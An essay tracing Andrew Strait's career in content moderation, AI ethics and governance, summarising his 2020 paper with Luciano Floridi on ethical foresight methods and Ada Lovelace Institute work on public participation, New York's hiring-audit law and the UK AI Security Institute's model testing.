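# Andrew Strait: career and work in AI ethics and governance

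## Education and early career at Google and DeepMind

Andrew Strait is a specialist in AI ethics and governance. Strait began in content moderation at Google, then worked in ethics and policy at DeepMind, a London AI laboratory also owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Strait later became an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London think tank that studies how data and AI affect society, and has worked at the UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government, since April 2025.

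| Period | Organisation | Role |
|---|---|---|
| About 2011 to about 2018 | Google | Content moderation policy, in legal operations |
| About 2018 to 2020 | DeepMind | Ethics and policy researcher |
| 2020 to spring 2025 | Ada Lovelace Institute | Head of research partnerships, then associate director |
| Since April 2025 | AISI | Joined to lead the team on societal resilience |

The dates for Strait's time at Google and DeepMind are estimates, based mainly on *Content Moderation with Andrew Strait* (2020), an episode of the University of Ottawa podcast Wonks and War Rooms. In it, Strait says the Google job lasted about six and a half years and the DeepMind job two. Strait was already at the Ada Lovelace Institute when the episode came out on 2 December 2020. Strait also remembers rushed content removals "right before I left" Google, of the kind that NetzDG, Germany's law on online hate speech,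 encouraged. NetzDG took full effect at the start of 2018, so Strait probably left Google around then and joined in about 2011. The end of Strait's time at the institute is easier to date, because the institute advertised the associate director post in *Associate Director, Emerging Technology and Industry Practice* (2025), with a closing date of 28 April.

### Education

The fullest account of Strait's education is *Andrew Strait*, a profile on me.sh, a site that compiles professional biographies. The profile is a weak source because it gives no dates or sources and much of it is general praise. It lists a BA in American history and philosophy from Pomona College, an MPhil in European history from Cambridge, an MSc in Social Science of the Internet from the Oxford Internet Institute, and a research assistantship at Oxford's Digital Ethics Lab.

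Only the Oxford connection has better evidence. *Ethical Foresight Analysis* (Floridi and Strait, 2020), a paper on methods for anticipating ethical problems in new technology, lists the Oxford Internet Institute as Strait's affiliation. The Digital Ethics Lab reprinted the paper in its 2020 yearbook (Floridi and Strait, 2021). The reprint connects Strait to the lab's work but does not show that the lab employed Strait. In the podcast, Strait mentions a master's thesis without naming the university. The thesis fits the Oxford MSc, but the exact degree, the assistantship and both earlier degrees remain unconfirmed.

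Strait says the research for the thesis included interviews with companies that sell moderation services, about how their view of the job differed from that of a platform like Google or YouTube. Companies that moderated chat in video games dealt with little hate speech. Their usual problem was talk that discouraged other players from joining in, so they tried to detect whether someone felt hurt or angry rather than whether someone had broken a rule. Strait thought few proposals for regulating platforms took places like game chat into account.

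### Moderating content at Google

Strait was a legal operations specialist at Google, developing and implementing moderation policies on data protection, hate speech, terrorist content and child safety, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's staff biography. MIT Sloan Management Review and MyData's conference biography, *Andrew Strait* (2023), use almost the same wording, so the three are effectively one account. Me.sh lists a progression from assistant to analyst to policy specialist, which is plausible but has no other support.

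On the podcast, Strait explains that Google's moderators reviewed material in two stages. They first checked it against the product's own rules, which applied worldwide and prohibited, for example, campaigns of harassment against a particular person. Material that broke none of these rules could still go to legal review to determine whether a particular country's law required its removal. Strait did much of this legal work. One country's harassment law might make Google liable for a post that Google's own harassment policy allowed, and Thai law forbids insults to the king.

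The difference matters most for where content is removed. Google has no reason to keep material that breaks its own rules visible anywhere, but a country's law justifies removal only in that country. Strait points out that companies therefore have an incentive to split a product into national versions. Without a Thai version of Blogger, Google's blogging service, Thai law could determine what people in Canada can read.

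Part of Strait's job was writing what Strait calls the "bare bones" of a policy. Moderators applied it to real cases and escalated the strange or borderline ones. Strait and colleagues had to set up the procedure for reviewing those cases, and used what they learned to revise the policy.

### From a removal request to a decision

Requests under Europe's "right to be forgotten" are an example of legal review in data protection, one of the areas listed in Strait's biography. Strait has described how these requests affected the company, but not how any particular request was handled. The right dates from May 2014, when the European Court of Justice ruled that people can ask a search engine to remove certain results from searches for their name. The search engine must consider whether the information is "inaccurate, inadequate, irrelevant or excessive", and whether the public has an interest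 in finding it.

Google's *Right to be Forgotten Overview* and Google's *European privacy requests Search removals FAQs* set out the current procedure, which differs in some respects from that of Strait's years:

1. The person, or someone with legal authority to act for them, fills in a web form. It asks for the address of each page, the name that brings the page up in a search, and the reasons for delisting it. An automatic reply confirms receipt.
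2. Software sorts the requests. It can deal with simple cases, such as requests made in error, and sends the others to trained reviewers, some of whom work for outside contractors.
3. The reviewer weighs the person's rights against the public interest. If facts are missing, Google writes to ask for them and waits for an answer.
4. Google emails its decision, with a brief explanation if it refuses.
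5. If it agrees, Google drops the page from results for searches on that name, in the European versions of its search engine. It also uses location signals to hide the result from people who appear to be in the requester's country.

The page itself stays on the web, and can still come up in searches for something else.

Weighing the two interests requires the most judgment. In Google's example of an architect, details of the architect's private life may have little to do with the public role, so Google is more likely to delist them, but it will probably keep criticism of the architect's work. It will almost never delist information about a head of government. It defers strongly to a government's decision to keep a record online, gives weight to journalists' judgment that a story matters, and is much more willing to delist material about somebody's health or sexual orientation. Google also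 considers how old the information is. A report of an upcoming trial becomes outdated sooner if the trial ends without a conviction.

Google has more difficulty settling disputes about whether information is true, because it cannot call witnesses or take sworn evidence. It asks for reliable proof and gives considerable weight to a court judgment in the requester's favour.

The rules on territory were still in dispute in the early years. Malcolm, in *The Changing Landscape for Search Engines After Google Spain*, a talk giving Google's side, explained that requesters had to choose a country on the form so that Google knew which law applied and which national regulator would hear a complaint. Google then delisted links across the EU and European Free Trade Association states, such as Norway, although Malcolm thought it more logical to read the law as requiring removal in only one country. Google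 left the links on Google.com, even for users in Europe, and regulators objected, as Fortune (2014) reported.

Regulators also disliked Google's practice of telling a website which of its links had been removed. Google did not name the person who had requested the removal, but after one notice the *New York Times* published an article about the removal of links to five of its stories. The article risked drawing attention to the people in those stories. Google kept sending the details for years, but according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Removed Details From Right To Be Forgotten EU Takedown Notices* (2024), the notices no longer include the pages' addresses.

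By late 2019, people had asked Google to delist nearly 3.2 million web addresses, by the company's count. Fortune (2018) called it "a very strange situation" that a private company should be the first judge of so many legal complaints, but accepted that European courts had far too little capacity to handle them. The objection is also relevant to Strait's work, because whoever writes a moderation policy for legal complaints decides, at least at first, how the law applies to the people who complain.

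### What Strait took from the work

When Strait joined Google, the moderation team saw its main purpose as protecting free expression. Interviewers tested how job candidates would react to a request to remove material that was illegal in one country and political speech in another. The 2014 ruling challenged this view, and Strait remembers lawyers in the corridors announcing "the end of the free web". Over the following years, the team came to treat free expression as one of several rights, to be weighed against privacy and reputation, and Strait came to think this approach was better. The team's definition of hate speech, which covered calls for violence against a person or group, also proved too American because many European countries understood the term differently.

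Strait thinks it is impossible to moderate a global product adequately at scale. Each language needs reviewers who understand the local context, and in Sweden or Norway people with those skills can easily find better work. Contractors do much of the reviewing, but they pay badly and seldom provide the mental health care that reviewers of traumatic material need. Hiring more people makes it harder to train them and check their decisions. Software mostly helps order the review queue, by finding duplicates or moving a possible suicide to the front, though some services use it without human review to make decisions about copyright and images of child sexual abuse.

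Short legal deadlines can make matters worse. Strait thought NetzDG pushed companies to remove posts before checking them properly, and that the harm was done by the time a wrongly removed post was restored. His account rests on his own recollections of writing moderation rules and seeing where they failed, and he declined to speak for what Google or Facebook were doing by 2020.

Strait's preferred remedy was to change the product's design. One children's game Strait described made abusive messages invisible to everyone except the sender, who got no reply and, the designers hoped, lost interest. Abuse-prevention staff could suggest such features if they joined a project at the start and asked how people might misuse it. Strait felt that at Google they came in "at the very last second". Strait also said that people in AI ethics were already discussing how to design technology more thoughtfully,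 but had not yet drawn on what moderators knew.

### Ethics and policy at DeepMind

Strait spent his two years at DeepMind on its Ethics & Society team. According to his Ada Lovelace Institute biography, he managed internal AI ethics initiatives and oversaw the company's network of external partnerships.

DeepMind had announced the unit on 3 October 2017, probably some months before Strait arrived. *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society* (Legassick and Harding, 2017) describes two purposes for the unit, helping the people who build AI act ethically in their work and helping society foresee and shape AI's effects on it. Sean Legassick, a technology consultant, and Verity Harding, who had run public policy for Google in Europe, led the unit together. The announcement came soon after critics had attacked DeepMind over its use of health data, as SiliconANGLE's *Following health data controversy,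 Google's DeepMind forms AI ethics unit* (2017) noted.

The unit began with eight full-time researchers, six outside advisers called Fellows and nine partner institutions, according to Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups*, and DeepMind planned for it to have 25 full-time staff within a year. DeepMind (2017) mentioned in its review of the year that the philosopher Nick Bostrom was one of the Fellows. Digital Watch's *DeepMind launches Ethics & Society Unit* summarised the unit's principles, which committed it to work that was socially beneficial, rigorous, open, interdisciplinary and collaborative. DeepMind also had a separate ethics board, which it kept secret.

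Legassick and Harding wrote mostly about research, and much less about how the unit would advise colleagues building AI systems. DeepMind's job advert *Bioethicist, Ethics and Society* gives some idea of that internal work. It describes a team that works with projects across the organisation to consider their benefits and risks. The bioethicist would work with the life sciences teams to think through the effects of their research, and would help write ethical guidelines. The advert is undated and may describe a later period, but the work it describes matches the "internal AI ethics initiatives" in Strait's biography better than anything in the launch announcement.

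The partnerships are easier to trace, and several aimed to involve the public. On 4 October 2017 the Royal Society (2017), Britain's national academy of sciences, announced a series of public lectures on AI with DeepMind. They ran through 2018 as *You and AI*, after a study had found that only one in ten people in the UK recognised the term "machine learning". The RSA, a London society that works on social questions, planned citizens' juries with DeepMind, in which the public would consider the use of AI in criminal justice and democratic debate. Involve, a British charity for public participation, prepared a briefing for roundtables on how to give people an effective part in decisions about AI.

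It is unclear which of these Strait worked on. DeepMind agreed on the Royal Society lectures before Strait's likely arrival, and the biographies name no partner or internal project. Strait was also not a public face of the unit. For *AI for everyone*, a DeepMind podcast episode on the ethics of AI, the company put forward its chief operating officer, two research scientists and Harding. The biographies describe Strait's responsibilities, but not what advice Strait gave or whether DeepMind changed a project because of it.

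Strait's one substantial publication from these years is a paper with Floridi on how technology companies might foresee the ethical problems of their own products. Floridi and Strait date its literature review to early 2018, about when Strait was changing jobs. The journal received the manuscript in September 2019, when Strait was probably at DeepMind, though DeepMind is not listed in the author line.

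## Methods for foreseeing ethical harm: the 2020 paper with Luciano Floridi

Strait wrote *Ethical Foresight Analysis: What it is and Why it is Needed?* with the philosopher Luciano Floridi, and it appeared in the journal *Minds and Machines* on 9 March 2020. Floridi was affiliated with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI, and with the Oxford Internet Institute, while Strait listed only the Oxford Internet Institute. They report funding from PETRAS, a British research hub on the Internet of Things, and from a 2018 Facebook academic grant. The Facebook grant is relevant because they end by recommending methods tailored to technology companies, although they also use a Facebook product as an example of a risk that existing methods miss.

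Floridi and Strait use "ethical foresight analysis" as an umbrella term for ways of anticipating the ethical issues that a new technology may raise. Much of what the term covers predates their paper. Brey (2012), in *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies*, had already criticised three of the six families of method they cover and proposed another as an improvement. Floridi and Strait widened the review and asked how well the methods would work inside a company.

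### Why harm is hard to see in time

While a technology is still easy to change, developers know least about how people will use it. People first expected the telephone to be used mainly for broadcasting music. The tall bicycle of the nineteenth century developed into several designs because young racers wanted speed and the general public wanted safety. Floridi and Strait conclude from such cases that design alone does not determine a technology's effects, since different groups use it for their own purposes.

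Moral standards can also change. If an app diagnosed illness from health data, people might reject it as an invasion of privacy, or its medical benefits might lead them to see health data as less sensitive. A forecaster who applied today's idea of privacy would fail to predict the second outcome.

Floridi and Strait distinguish three kinds of change: slow changes in abstract moral principles, changes in institutions' rules, and small changes in local circumstances. They think good methods predict the small changes most reliably, because fewer unknowns affect them, but they give no figures.

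Ethical review differs from the legal review Strait had done at Google. An ethical reviewer has no law to start from, and must first work out what the harm is and whether people will still see it as harm later.

### Six families of method

**Delphi studies and prediction markets** pool many people's judgments. In a Delphi study, experts from different fields answer questions anonymously and without talking to one another. A facilitator looks for points of agreement and sends out further rounds until the list of likely outcomes is short. In a prediction market, people bet on what will happen, and the market combines their bets into one forecast. Google and Microsoft have used these markets to predict when products would launch.

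Floridi and Strait found no recorded use of prediction markets to forecast a technology's ethical effects. They say these markets are widely used in healthcare to predict ethical issues, but the article they cite is, judging by its title, about forecasting infectious disease. They also say that any method that consults a broad range of people may reveal a company's secrets, and that its forecast is of little use if some of those people misunderstand the technology.

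**Technology assessment** is broader and tries to study how a technology will affect every part of life it touches. In the classical version, experts report to decision-makers. Other versions bring in the public, and "constructive" assessment involves citizens and other affected groups in developing the product from the start. Designing by Debate, which a reviewer of the paper suggested adding, begins by mapping existing rules and the groups that developers usually overlook. Those groups then take part in intensive sessions, and the organisers check and combine the results.

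Floridi and Strait think these methods give outsiders their clearest chance to be heard. But the methods are expensive, can badly delay a launch and make secrecy difficult. Floridi and Strait consider them better suited to building ethical principles into a product than to predicting what will go wrong with it.

**Ethical technology assessment**, which Elin Palm and Sven Ove Hansson proposed in 2006, avoids guessing about the distant future. The analyst interviews developers repeatedly, from early research until well after launch, and uses any concerns to improve the design. The interviews follow a checklist of nine topics, including privacy, sustainability and international relations. Brey objected that the list left out autonomy, human dignity and informed consent. Floridi and Strait worry more that most of the people interviewed are the product's own developers, who may undervalue a problem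 that is obvious to outsiders.

**Techno-ethical scenarios** extend much further into the future and allow for changes in morality itself. The forecaster describes current moral beliefs and past controversies, predicts the promises and objections people will make about the new technology, and then judges which resolution of the dispute is most plausible. Self-driving cars, for instance, might change how planners lay out cities, then how people judge those who still drive petrol cars, then insurance and accident law, and eventually ideas about who is to blame for a road death. Brey had pointed out that this method predicts what people will argue about, which may differ from what ought to concern them. Reasoning from past disputes can also miss harms that have no precedent.

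**ETICA**, a European project whose name stands for Ethical Issues of Emerging ICT Applications, searched government, academic and public documents for ethical concerns about information technology. Its researchers looked for statistical links between technologies and ethical terms, and used thought experiments, including a story about a virtual intelligence that decides to destroy itself. They then ranked the issues and made recommendations to policymakers. Floridi and Strait complain that nobody checked the sources individually and that the recommendations, such as recognising that ethical issues depend on their context, were too general to act on.

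**Anticipatory technology ethics**, which Brey and Deborah Johnson pioneered, combines parts of the other methods. The analyst looks separately at a whole technology, the products that come from it, and the ways people use each product. Nuclear technology raises the question of whether anyone should develop it, since it makes bombs possible. Petrol cars raise a question about one product, because cars can also run on electricity. Brey proposes asking engineers about the technology itself and using existing forecasts and expert panels to imagine future products and uses.

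Floridi and Strait illustrate the last level, that of use, with powerful video-editing software:

- **Intended use:** film professionals edit their work with it.
- **Unintended use:** a terrorist organisation makes high-quality propaganda with it.
- **Collateral effect:** the software becomes the film industry's standard, and because it takes money and expertise to master, aspiring producers on low incomes find it harder to break in.

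The analyst would then judge how likely each problem is and which to address first. Strait had worked on policy for terrorist content at Google, so he was familiar with the second kind of problem. A company that looked only for abuse would miss the third, which can happen even if every customer uses the software as intended.

Brey divides the level of use a little differently, into the morality of a purpose, unintended harm to users, and harm to non-users. If a drug causes cancer in some patients, that harm belongs in Brey's second group. In Floridi and Strait's version, it would have to count as a collateral effect, together with harm to people who never took the drug.

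Strait and Floridi think this method shares the others' problems with time, sources and incomplete checklists. They also cite research by Katie Shilton, who found that design teams struggle to imagine the social effects of infrastructure that users never see. The teams she studied usually needed a finished prototype before they could begin, and by then they had already built some values into the design.

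### Obstacles inside companies

Few of the methods explain who in a company should do the work, where the review should sit, or how a large organisation could run it for many products.

The methods also can't determine which ethical framework a company should use. Privacy and autonomy matter more in some places than in others, which is a serious difficulty for a product that launches worldwide. Strait had seen this in his experience with national definitions of hate speech. Floridi and Strait leave the choice to the ethicist, but suggest applying several ethical theories to the same product or starting from a regional standard such as the European Commission's 2019 guidelines for trustworthy AI.

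Strait and Floridi also argue that the methods do not account for who is making the product. When Facebook announced a dating service, it faced questions that a small dating company would not have, because it could connect the service with its other products and their data.

The hardest problem is that companies want to launch quickly and in secret, while interviews and focus groups take time and may reveal plans to competitors. Floridi and Strait concede that no effective method can fully overcome this. That is a large concession in a paper about improving ethical review in companies, because a better method will not help a company that has no reason to wait for its results.

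### What Floridi and Strait proposed

Strait and Floridi first propose a new method that takes account of a company's reputation, its users and its other products. They also suggest making foresight one part of a larger ethics process with strong support from senior executives. Companies could combine foresight with human rights assessments, studies of users, and reviews before and after launch, and could publish anonymous case studies for public comment.

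The most original suggestion is to simulate malicious users. A company planning a dating app could train AI agents on data about people who had abused similar services. It would then release the agents into a test version of the app to see whether its rules on acceptable use held up against their attacks. This would be faster than interviews and keep the product secret.

Floridi and Strait admit that a simulation needs a controlled setting and a clear definition of what counts as a result, and that it may have too many variables and too little data to be reliable. It would also share a weakness they found in techno-ethical scenarios, because agents that imitate past abusers are most likely to find familiar kinds of abuse. Attacks on the app would not reveal harms that involve no attacker, such as the one to low-income film producers.

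They end with five conclusions:

1. Foresight methods cannot choose an ethical framework, so analysts should use several.
2. The methods forecast some combination of the effects of a technology, a product and its uses. Researchers still need to find the best way to cover all three.
3. All the methods gather qualitative evidence. Experts seem best for questions about a whole field of technology, and wider consultation for a particular product.
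4. Foresight should continue throughout design, because a single exercise soon goes out of date.
5. Some methods produce one prediction or set of guidelines and others produce several possible futures. Which is better depends on what the company wants to use them for.

The third conclusion goes too far, since prediction markets produce numbers and ETICA's researchers analysed their documents statistically.

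### Have such forecasts been any good?

Brey had warned that speculation about future technology is "often way off the mark", which can leave ethicists studying the wrong problems. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) had objected more strongly that ethicists begin with "if this becomes possible" and then discuss the consequences as though it were certain. According to one workshop report, brain implants had let paralysed patients send 2 bits of information a minute in 2002 and 40 a few years later, and at a similar rate of progress they might communicate at the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann thought that such extrapolation turned a possibility into something people felt they must prepare for. Because ethical attention is scarce, Nordmann wanted people to direct it at existing technologies that needed it rather than at incredible futures.

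Floridi and Strait do not cite Nordmann. The objection only slightly weakens their main proposal, that companies examine products they are already building. It is a more serious problem for techno-ethical scenarios, which can depend on a long chain of guesses.

In *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the philosopher Seth Lazar gives examples of failed forecasts about digital technology, which is closer to Strait's field. Writers predicted that recommendation algorithms would trap people in "filter bubbles", where they would meet only views like their own, but the effects were much more complicated. Others expected targeted advertising to control people's behaviour, but research found modest effects, if any. Some thought that AI-generated content would destroy democratic institutions by itself. Lazar sees a common mistake in inferring what society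 will become from what a technology can do. The telephone and bicycle examples are warnings against the same mistake.

Lazar still defends foresight, because some harms may arrive too quickly to fix afterwards. The remedy is to make conditional claims about which particular dangers become more likely if a system gains a certain ability and society's institutions stay roughly as they are. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, likewise defend speculation that starts from the best evidence about the present.

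Researchers warned early that machine learning could discriminate against minorities, and Lazar believes their warnings reduced the harm. But the cases Lazar cites, including Google's photo labelling and facial recognition, involved faults that people found in working systems, so they are better evidence that harm can be caught early than that it can be foreseen.

Other researchers accept the need for foresight but criticise the methods. De Jong (2025), in *Ethics Readiness of Technology*, adopts Floridi and Strait's term but objects that they and others use "emerging" for very different stages of development. The criticism is fair, as Floridi and Strait's definition runs from early research to public testing. For the earliest stages, de Jong recommends examining the promises people make about a technology and who benefits from them. De Jong considers predicting particular consequences more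 useful once there are prototypes. On this view, quantum sensors are ready for detailed predictions, but quantum computing is still too immature.

Umbrello, Bernstein and colleagues (2023), in *From speculation to reality*, tried Brey's method in a European project on climate engineering, neurotechnology and virtual and augmented reality. They found that it relied too heavily on experts, focused on harms at the expense of benefits, gave too little attention to how effects change over time, and treated some foresight activities as optional. They also compared several plausible futures instead of asking which was most likely, since that depends on whom one asks. This is a clearer answer than Floridi and Strait's fifth conclusion, although a company with a limited budget would still have to decide which future to prepare for.

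*Crowdsourcing Impacts* (2022) examined whether online crowdsourcing could cheaply involve more people in foresight. Even if it can, a company would have to describe its unreleased product to strangers.

### Evidence from a trial

Floridi and Strait compared published methods and criticisms of those methods, but did not test any of them. They chose the methods mainly by how often other writers cited them, which is a poor guide to what companies use or what works. Their review makes a good case that existing methods fit companies badly, but it cannot show which method predicts harm best. Their claim that a new method is "feasible" is a judgment, because they did not build it.

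Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, tested two related methods. In ten workshops, 54 people listed the benefits and risks of an AI product and ways to reduce the risks. Some teams used a "futures wheel", working outwards from the product through rings of consequences. Others imagined what a particular person affected by it would see, think and feel. A third group brainstormed freely. The product was a chatbot companion in the first six workshops, where the structured methods clearly did better than free brainstorming. The researchers therefore dropped free brainstorming from the remaining four, which were about a system for allocating donated kidneys.

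Half the teams also had an AI assistant that ran on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. Teams with the assistant found 96 risks for the chatbot, compared with 80 for teams without it, and raters judged the assisted teams' risks more plausible. For the kidney system, the totals were 46 and 42, with no significant difference in plausibility. People's own ideas dealt more with long-term effects on society, while the assistant mostly suggested failures of the AI model. One participant noticed that the team became "less critical of what the tool said" when the team was short of time.

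The trial only weakly supports Floridi and Strait's belief that a structured method is worth having. Each combination of product, method and AI help seems to have had just one team, so a difference between methods could be a difference between teams. The raters, who worked in law or AI engineering, judged how plausible and serious each risk seemed, but Govers and colleagues did not follow real products to see which predicted harms occurred.

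## Interview studies and policy analysis at the Ada Lovelace Institute

After working on AI ethics at DeepMind, Strait studied companies from the outside at the Ada Lovelace Institute, and increasingly asked which laws might make them more careful.

The Nuffield Foundation, a British charitable trust, set up the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2018. Its partners included the Alan Turing Institute, the Royal Society and techUK, a trade association for technology companies, according to one of the institute's job adverts. The institute accepts no funding from technology companies, whereas Floridi and Strait's 2020 paper was supported by a Facebook grant.

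Strait's exact start date at the institute is unknown. Only me.sh lists the title of head of research partnerships, and it gives no dates, so this may not have been Strait's first post there. Strait was an associate director by 2023, according to MyData's conference biography. Strait probably left in March 2025, since the job at AISI started in April, but this is unconfirmed.

As associate director, Strait was responsible for research on emerging technology and industry practice. The Ada Lovelace Institute's advert for a successor describes a team of six that studied how new technologies affect people, mainly in the UK, and whether audits, impact assessments and tests of AI models work. The associate director managed the team and sat on the institute's seven-person leadership group. Strait therefore appears as an author of some of the team's work and a contributor to the rest.

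### Public participation in AI labs

By 2023, several AI companies were calling for more public input into their systems. In *Going public* (2023), Lara Groves, Aidan Peppin, Strait and Jenny Brennan, all of the institute, investigated how far such companies used public participation, which means giving people affected by a technology a part in decisions about its design or use. Groves led the interviews, with support from Peppin and Brennan, and coded the transcripts.

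The subject was close to Strait's previous job. One of the few public examples the researchers found was the RSA's citizens' jury with DeepMind.

Between September 2022 and January 2023, the researchers held 12 video interviews, each an hour long. Nine were with people at AI companies, from start-ups to large firms, and three were with outside experts. The researchers had sent 47 personal invitations and posted on two online message boards for people working on responsible technology. Twelve people explicitly declined, a couple of them because of burnout.

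The interviewees liked the idea of participation. Some thought companies owed it to the public, and others thought it would lead to better products and higher profits. But when asked which methods they had used, most described methods they had only heard of. The most common practice was to consult outside experts about a product, rather than members of the public.

Participation costs money before it produces anything, and many practitioners had no training in working with community groups. Responsibility for participation was often unclear, and companies did not reward the people who took it on. Companies also had little reason to publish what they learned, because competitors might use it and critics might attack it. One interviewee recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from the participants.

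Foundation models, large AI models trained on broad data and adapted to many uses, make participation harder. Patients can discuss a medical device because they know what it is for, but a foundation model has no single purpose. One interviewee had brought members of the public together to discuss AI models in general, but the discussion lacked focus and the company did not think it had a useful effect. This fits Floridi and Strait's earlier view that wide consultation works best for a particular product.

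Groves and colleagues conclude that AI companies probably make little use of participation. They had mostly recruited people already interested in the subject, and even these people knew of few examples. This is reasonable, but the interviewees often did not know what other teams were doing, and some may have kept quiet about confidential projects. Twelve interviews are enough to identify an obstacle and explain how it works, but too few to show how many companies face it. People who care about participation may also be more frustrated than their colleagues, and all the interviewees worked in North America or Europe.

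The researchers also placed the methods on Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder" of citizen participation, which runs from manipulation of the public to full public control. They counted surveys as non-participation, crowdsourcing and user testing as tokenism, and citizens' juries, audits and impact assessments as forms of real power. Rating audits and impact assessments this highly seems generous, because an audit gives the public little power unless somebody has to act on it.

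In December 2023 the institute published *Going public*, a longer version for policymakers. Groves (2023), the only named author, credits Strait, Peppin, Brennan and others with "substantive input". Because the study was exploratory, Groves makes no firm policy recommendations, but suggests that companies try out participation openly and that a coalition not led by industry write standards for it. Groves also suggests that governments could require some public participation in the AI systems they buy. The evidence was already becoming dated when the report was published, because in May 2023, after the interviews, OpenAI had invited proposals for a democratic way to decide what rules AI systems should follow.

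### New York's audits of hiring software

A law can require companies to examine their own systems when they have little reason to do so. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first to require independent bias audits of commercial AI systems. An algorithmic audit checks an automated system against a stated standard. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf et al., 2024) examines the law mainly through the experience of auditors. Groves and Strait wrote the paper with Jacob Metcalf and Briana Vecchione of Data & Society, an American research institute, and Alayna Kennedy, an independent researcher.

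The law applies to employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people. Each year they must have an independent auditor check the tool for racial and gender bias. They must publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 a day.

The auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its members that the tool moves forward. The auditor then divides this by the rate for the most-selected group to get an "impact ratio". If a tool moves 60% of men and 42% of women forward, the women's impact ratio is 0.42 ÷ 0.60, or 0.7. If the tool produces scores instead, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

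By convention, American regulators may investigate a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so the employer in this example would have to publish its ratio of 0.7 but could keep using the tool. Lawmakers relied on publicity to pressure employers and help applicants make informed choices.

Very few audits were public. Groves and colleagues first found 19, five of them from software vendors that the law did not cover. In the related study *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

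These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law, because the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Two employers with the same software can reach opposite conclusions. An employer with no published audit may be ignoring the law, may have decided its tool isn't covered, or may not use such a tool. Groves and colleagues explain this well, but their later reference to "extremely low compliance" goes further than their evidence.

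Interviewees who knew how the city had drafted the law blamed lobbying by vendors and large employers for its narrow scope. The researchers found some support for this in 46 public comments on the draft rules. Vendors had asked for narrower definitions, while civil society groups often wanted to remove the words "substantially assist". Some of the researchers had submitted comments themselves, so they were not neutral observers.

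The researchers sent 42 invitations and interviewed 17 people between July 2023 and January 2024, though the February preprint of *Auditing Work* (2024) reports 16. The interviewees disagreed about what an auditor should do. Some calculated the ratios and wrote the report, while others prepared a client's data, advised on reducing bias or certified audits. Some thought giving advice compromised an auditor's independence, but one said a good audit was impossible without first helping clients manage their data better. Some employers had even asked another of their own departments to do the audit.

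Auditors also struggled to get reliable data. Vendors often held the data and were reluctant to share it, and the law did not require them to. One auditor said it would be very easy to choose rows of data that gave "stellar results". A client with no record of applicants' gender assumed that half were women, because about half the population is. Auditors guessed people's race or gender from their names, although the rules prohibited this.

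The law did have some benefits. One interviewee compared it to a first pancake, which always turns out badly but has to come before the better ones. Another said the audits had led clients to document their AI systems and to talk about responsible use.

Groves and colleagues recommend that future laws place duties on vendors as well as employers, and that a regulator collect the audits in one public place. They also want definitions that favour the people affected, professional standards for auditors, and a legal right for certified auditors to obtain data. Impact assessments, which consider a system's likely effects, could supplement audits. In 2022, Strait had worked on one with Groves, Brennan, Peppin and Inioluwa Deborah Raji for healthcare companies that wanted access to a collection of medical images. That assessment included a panel of patients and members of the public, which is closer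 to real participation than anything in New York's law.

The seventeen interviews are more informative about these audits than the twelve were about the AI industry, because few people had carried out such audits in the law's first months. But auditors have a commercial interest in broader audit laws, and they could not say whether the law had made hiring fairer. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) later collected and analysed the published audits, which are a useful check on auditors' accounts of their own work.

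The law remains in force. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (November 2026) describes it as requiring audits of certain hiring tools and reporting of impact ratios.

### Testing AI models without legal powers

Britain had taken a different approach. AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, was a government body that tested AI models but could not make companies cooperate. *Safety first?*, an Ada Lovelace Institute blog post, criticised AISI on 17 May 2024, just before an international AI summit in Seoul. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* credits the argument to Matt Davies, Strait and Michael Birtwistle. Strait joined AISI less than a year after the post appeared.

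Strait's co-author Davies had advised members of the Labour Party's shadow cabinet, according to the Bennett School's *Matt Davies*. Birtwistle, another co-author and the institute's associate director for law and policy, had led work on regulation at the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, according to IAPP's *Michael Birtwistle*.

They argue that AISI's evaluations cannot establish that an AI system is safe. Developers can train a model on the test questions or choose the tests that suit it. A small change to a model can also remove its safety features, so AISI might approve one version while the public uses another. Most fundamentally, safety depends on how people use a product. Testing GPT-4, a foundation model, reveals little about the safety of an app built on it, because the app may have different users and fail in different ways.

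The post drew on conversations with dozens of people who worked on evaluations or on safety in other industries. Many evaluators said that current practice suited companies better than regulators or the public. Companies tended to test for performance and for failures that would embarrass them, and gave less attention to problems with wider social effects.

Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had promised AISI access to their latest models before release. Citing news reports, Davies, Strait and Birtwistle wrote that three of the four major developers had not provided it when AISI asked. Even with access, testers could usually only send the model prompts and study its replies. They could not inspect the training data, which made it hard to know what dangerous abilities to look for.

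The post proposes two changes. AISI should work with the regulators of particular sectors to test AI products where people actually use them, including tools that the government itself was trying out. Parliament should also give AISI and those regulators power to:

- demand access to models, training data and documents, including information about energy use and working conditions
- block the release of models or products that seem too dangerous
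- remove unsafe products from the market.

Davies, Strait and Birtwistle compare the voluntary system to one in which drug companies set the standards for their own medicines and nobody can refuse approval. They think testing is "meaningless" without the power to act on the results.

In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government said that it would first study the abilities and risks of advanced AI, then use what it learned to decide on regulation. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) similarly argues that governments need evidence that does not come from AI companies, and that institutes like AISI connect the science with policy.

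All Tech Is Human adds that AISI does not claim to certify any system as safe. Tests can therefore be useful even if they cannot prove safety. Some dangers also depend less on the product than the post implies. In *Our First Year*, AISI's leaders, Ilott and Leung, recall that the summit before AISI's creation warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". It is worth knowing whether a model can help someone carry out a major cyber-attack, whichever app contains it.

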